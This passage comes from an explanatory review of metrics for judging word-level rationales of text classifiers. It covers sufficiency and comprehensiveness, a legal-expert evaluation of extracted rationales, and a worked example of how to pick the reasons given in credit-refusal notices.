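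A beam search can miss the true limits, and the normalised scores then overstate how well an explanation does. Limits that have stopped changing suggest, but don't prove, that the search has found the true ones. For texts of up to 12 words, the recursion over subsets described earlier can check the limits with at most 4,096 forward passes, even though 12 words have 479 million orders.

Normalised scores can't evaluate direct search, because a search that finds the best possible rationale scores 1 by construction, whatever the classifier. Its raw score is the best achievable score, so it reflects the classifier and the replacement function. Edin and colleagues include the work of Hase and colleagues among eleven studies whose comparisons between classifiers may be misleading.

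### What a sufficiency score captures

Even for a single classifier, it is unclear what a good (low) sufficiency score implies about the words in a rationale. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) studied this on six datasets, with rationales marked by people or taken from existing word-level labels. They fine-tuned four small language models on each task, three times each. They reasoned that if low sufficiency means the rationale words are informative, those words should be easy for a model to identify and should help it learn the task.

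Neither prediction held up. Sufficiency showed no relation to how well a model could learn to pick out the marked words. To test whether the marked words help, Kamp and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes the model's attention towards them. The penalty improved average performance on 6 to 8 of 14 task versions, depending on the model. For BERT, datasets with better sufficiency tended to gain more (a correlation of −0.49), but with six datasets this could easily be chance (p = 0.33).

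Across individual texts, the pattern was the opposite of the one expected. In the task where the penalty helped BERT most, the resulting classifier was 62 percentage points more accurate on the tenth of texts with the worst sufficiency than on the tenth with the best. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score measures the influence of the words outside the rationale, and rename it "contextual impact".

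Part of that pattern is built into their version of the score, which appears to use the probability of the correct label instead of the predicted one. With two classes, a score above 0.5 is possible only if the classifier gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, which means its original prediction was right, and a score below −0.5 is possible only if that prediction was wrong. The result at the extremes is therefore weak evidence about context. The finding that good sufficiency doesn't predict which rationales help is more informative, but people chose the words in those rationales, and a search might choose others.

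The new name is apt in any case, because sufficiency is a difference and doesn't measure how much the rationale contributes. Suppose the classifier's confidence is 0.97 on a full text, 0.95 on its rationale alone, and 0.50 on a blank text. For a second text, the figures are 0.60, 0.58, and 0.57. Both rationales have a sufficiency of 0.02, but the first provides almost all of the full text's gain in confidence over a blank text (0.45 of 0.47), while the second provides only a third (0.01 of 0.03).

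### Rationales in front of a legal expert

The most direct comparison of metrics with human judgement uses a score that takes the blank text into account. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier on 3,146 cases from the European Court of Human Rights to predict whether the court had found a violation. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. They then extracted rationales with two methods. MaRC adjusts a mask until the visible words are sufficient, comprehensive and few, so it optimises the metrics almost directly. ISR tries several scoring methods and rationale lengths for each text and keeps the rationale whose removal changes the prediction most.

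MaRC beat every other method on normalised versions of both metrics, where higher is better. It scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, against 0.25 and 0.45 for random words. ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, so its rationales were barely more sufficient than random ones.

For the human evaluation, one legal expert read the facts of ten cases in which the court had found a violation and marked the passages that supported this outcome. A second expert then saw only the rationales from MaRC, ISR and the first expert, 30 sets in all, and judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to conclude that there had been one. Four legal experts had worked out the guidelines over twelve pilot decisions.

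MaRC's rationales failed both tests in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's failed both in nine. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or stopped just before the important fact. MaRC's rationales had these problems even though it selected more tokens than the first expert across the ten cases (5,183 compared with 3,959). The expert chose whole passages that told the story in order, while MaRC spread its tokens over nearly twice as many pieces.

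This is good evidence that high scores don't make a rationale usable as a legal justification. It is much weaker evidence that the rationales misdescribe the classifier, because the classifier may well predict violations from dates, names and phrases that no lawyer would cite. Only one person judged the rationales, and the ten cases all had the same outcome.

Namazov and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked tokens from the data, retrained the classifier and measured how far its performance fell. By this measure ISR did better than MaRC, and attention weights did best. MaRC's good scores on sufficiency and comprehensiveness therefore don't establish that it found the words that mattered most.

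Language models could make such evaluations cheaper, but the three open models in the study (Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2) were poor substitutes for the expert. The best agreement with the expert was a Cohen's kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. These models are old, so newer ones may do better.

### Why the criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no metric suits every purpose, because a list of words alone doesn't specify a claim about the classifier. Specifying one also requires choosing which altered inputs to compare with the original, which results support the explanation, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in this form and find that the criteria differ in exactly these choices.

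The four-word example from an earlier section has a third candidate besides {2, 3}, which scores best on sufficiency, and {3, 4}, which scores best on comprehensiveness. Hiding only word 1 lowers the score by 0.60, while hiding only word 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05, respectively. Infidelity measures how well the numbers attached to the words predict these drops.

| Top two words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
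|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| {2, 3} | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| {3, 4} | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Occlusion scores each word by exactly the drop from removing it, so its infidelity is 0, but its top two words are the worst of the three pairs on the other two criteria. Each explanation in the table is a correct answer to a different question, so more data or a better search would not make the criteria agree.

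Shanklin and colleagues offer no experiment, so their case depends on whether a real setting can settle the choice. They examine credit refusals in the United States, where lenders must by law state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit applications by 2.5. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications.

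Treating the risk score as v gives the following results for three possible notices:

| Reasons in the notice | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, recent applications | 4 | 5.5 |
| Short history, missed payments | 6.5 | 7 |
| Short history, heavy use of credit | 5.5 | 4 |

The notice based on Shapley values is the most sufficient and a fair summary of the lender's grounds. But correcting either factor in the joint effect would lower the score by 4, more than correcting anything the notice mentions. If the record of heavy credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, because the notice doesn't mention it. Shanklin and colleagues note that these notices exist partly to help people find errors and improve their applications, which favours a criterion closer to comprehensiveness.

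The purpose of the notice rules out some formulas but does not determine a single one. If either of two factors were enough to trigger the same penalty, correcting only one would not remove it, so a rule based on single corrections would omit both reasons from the applicant's notice.
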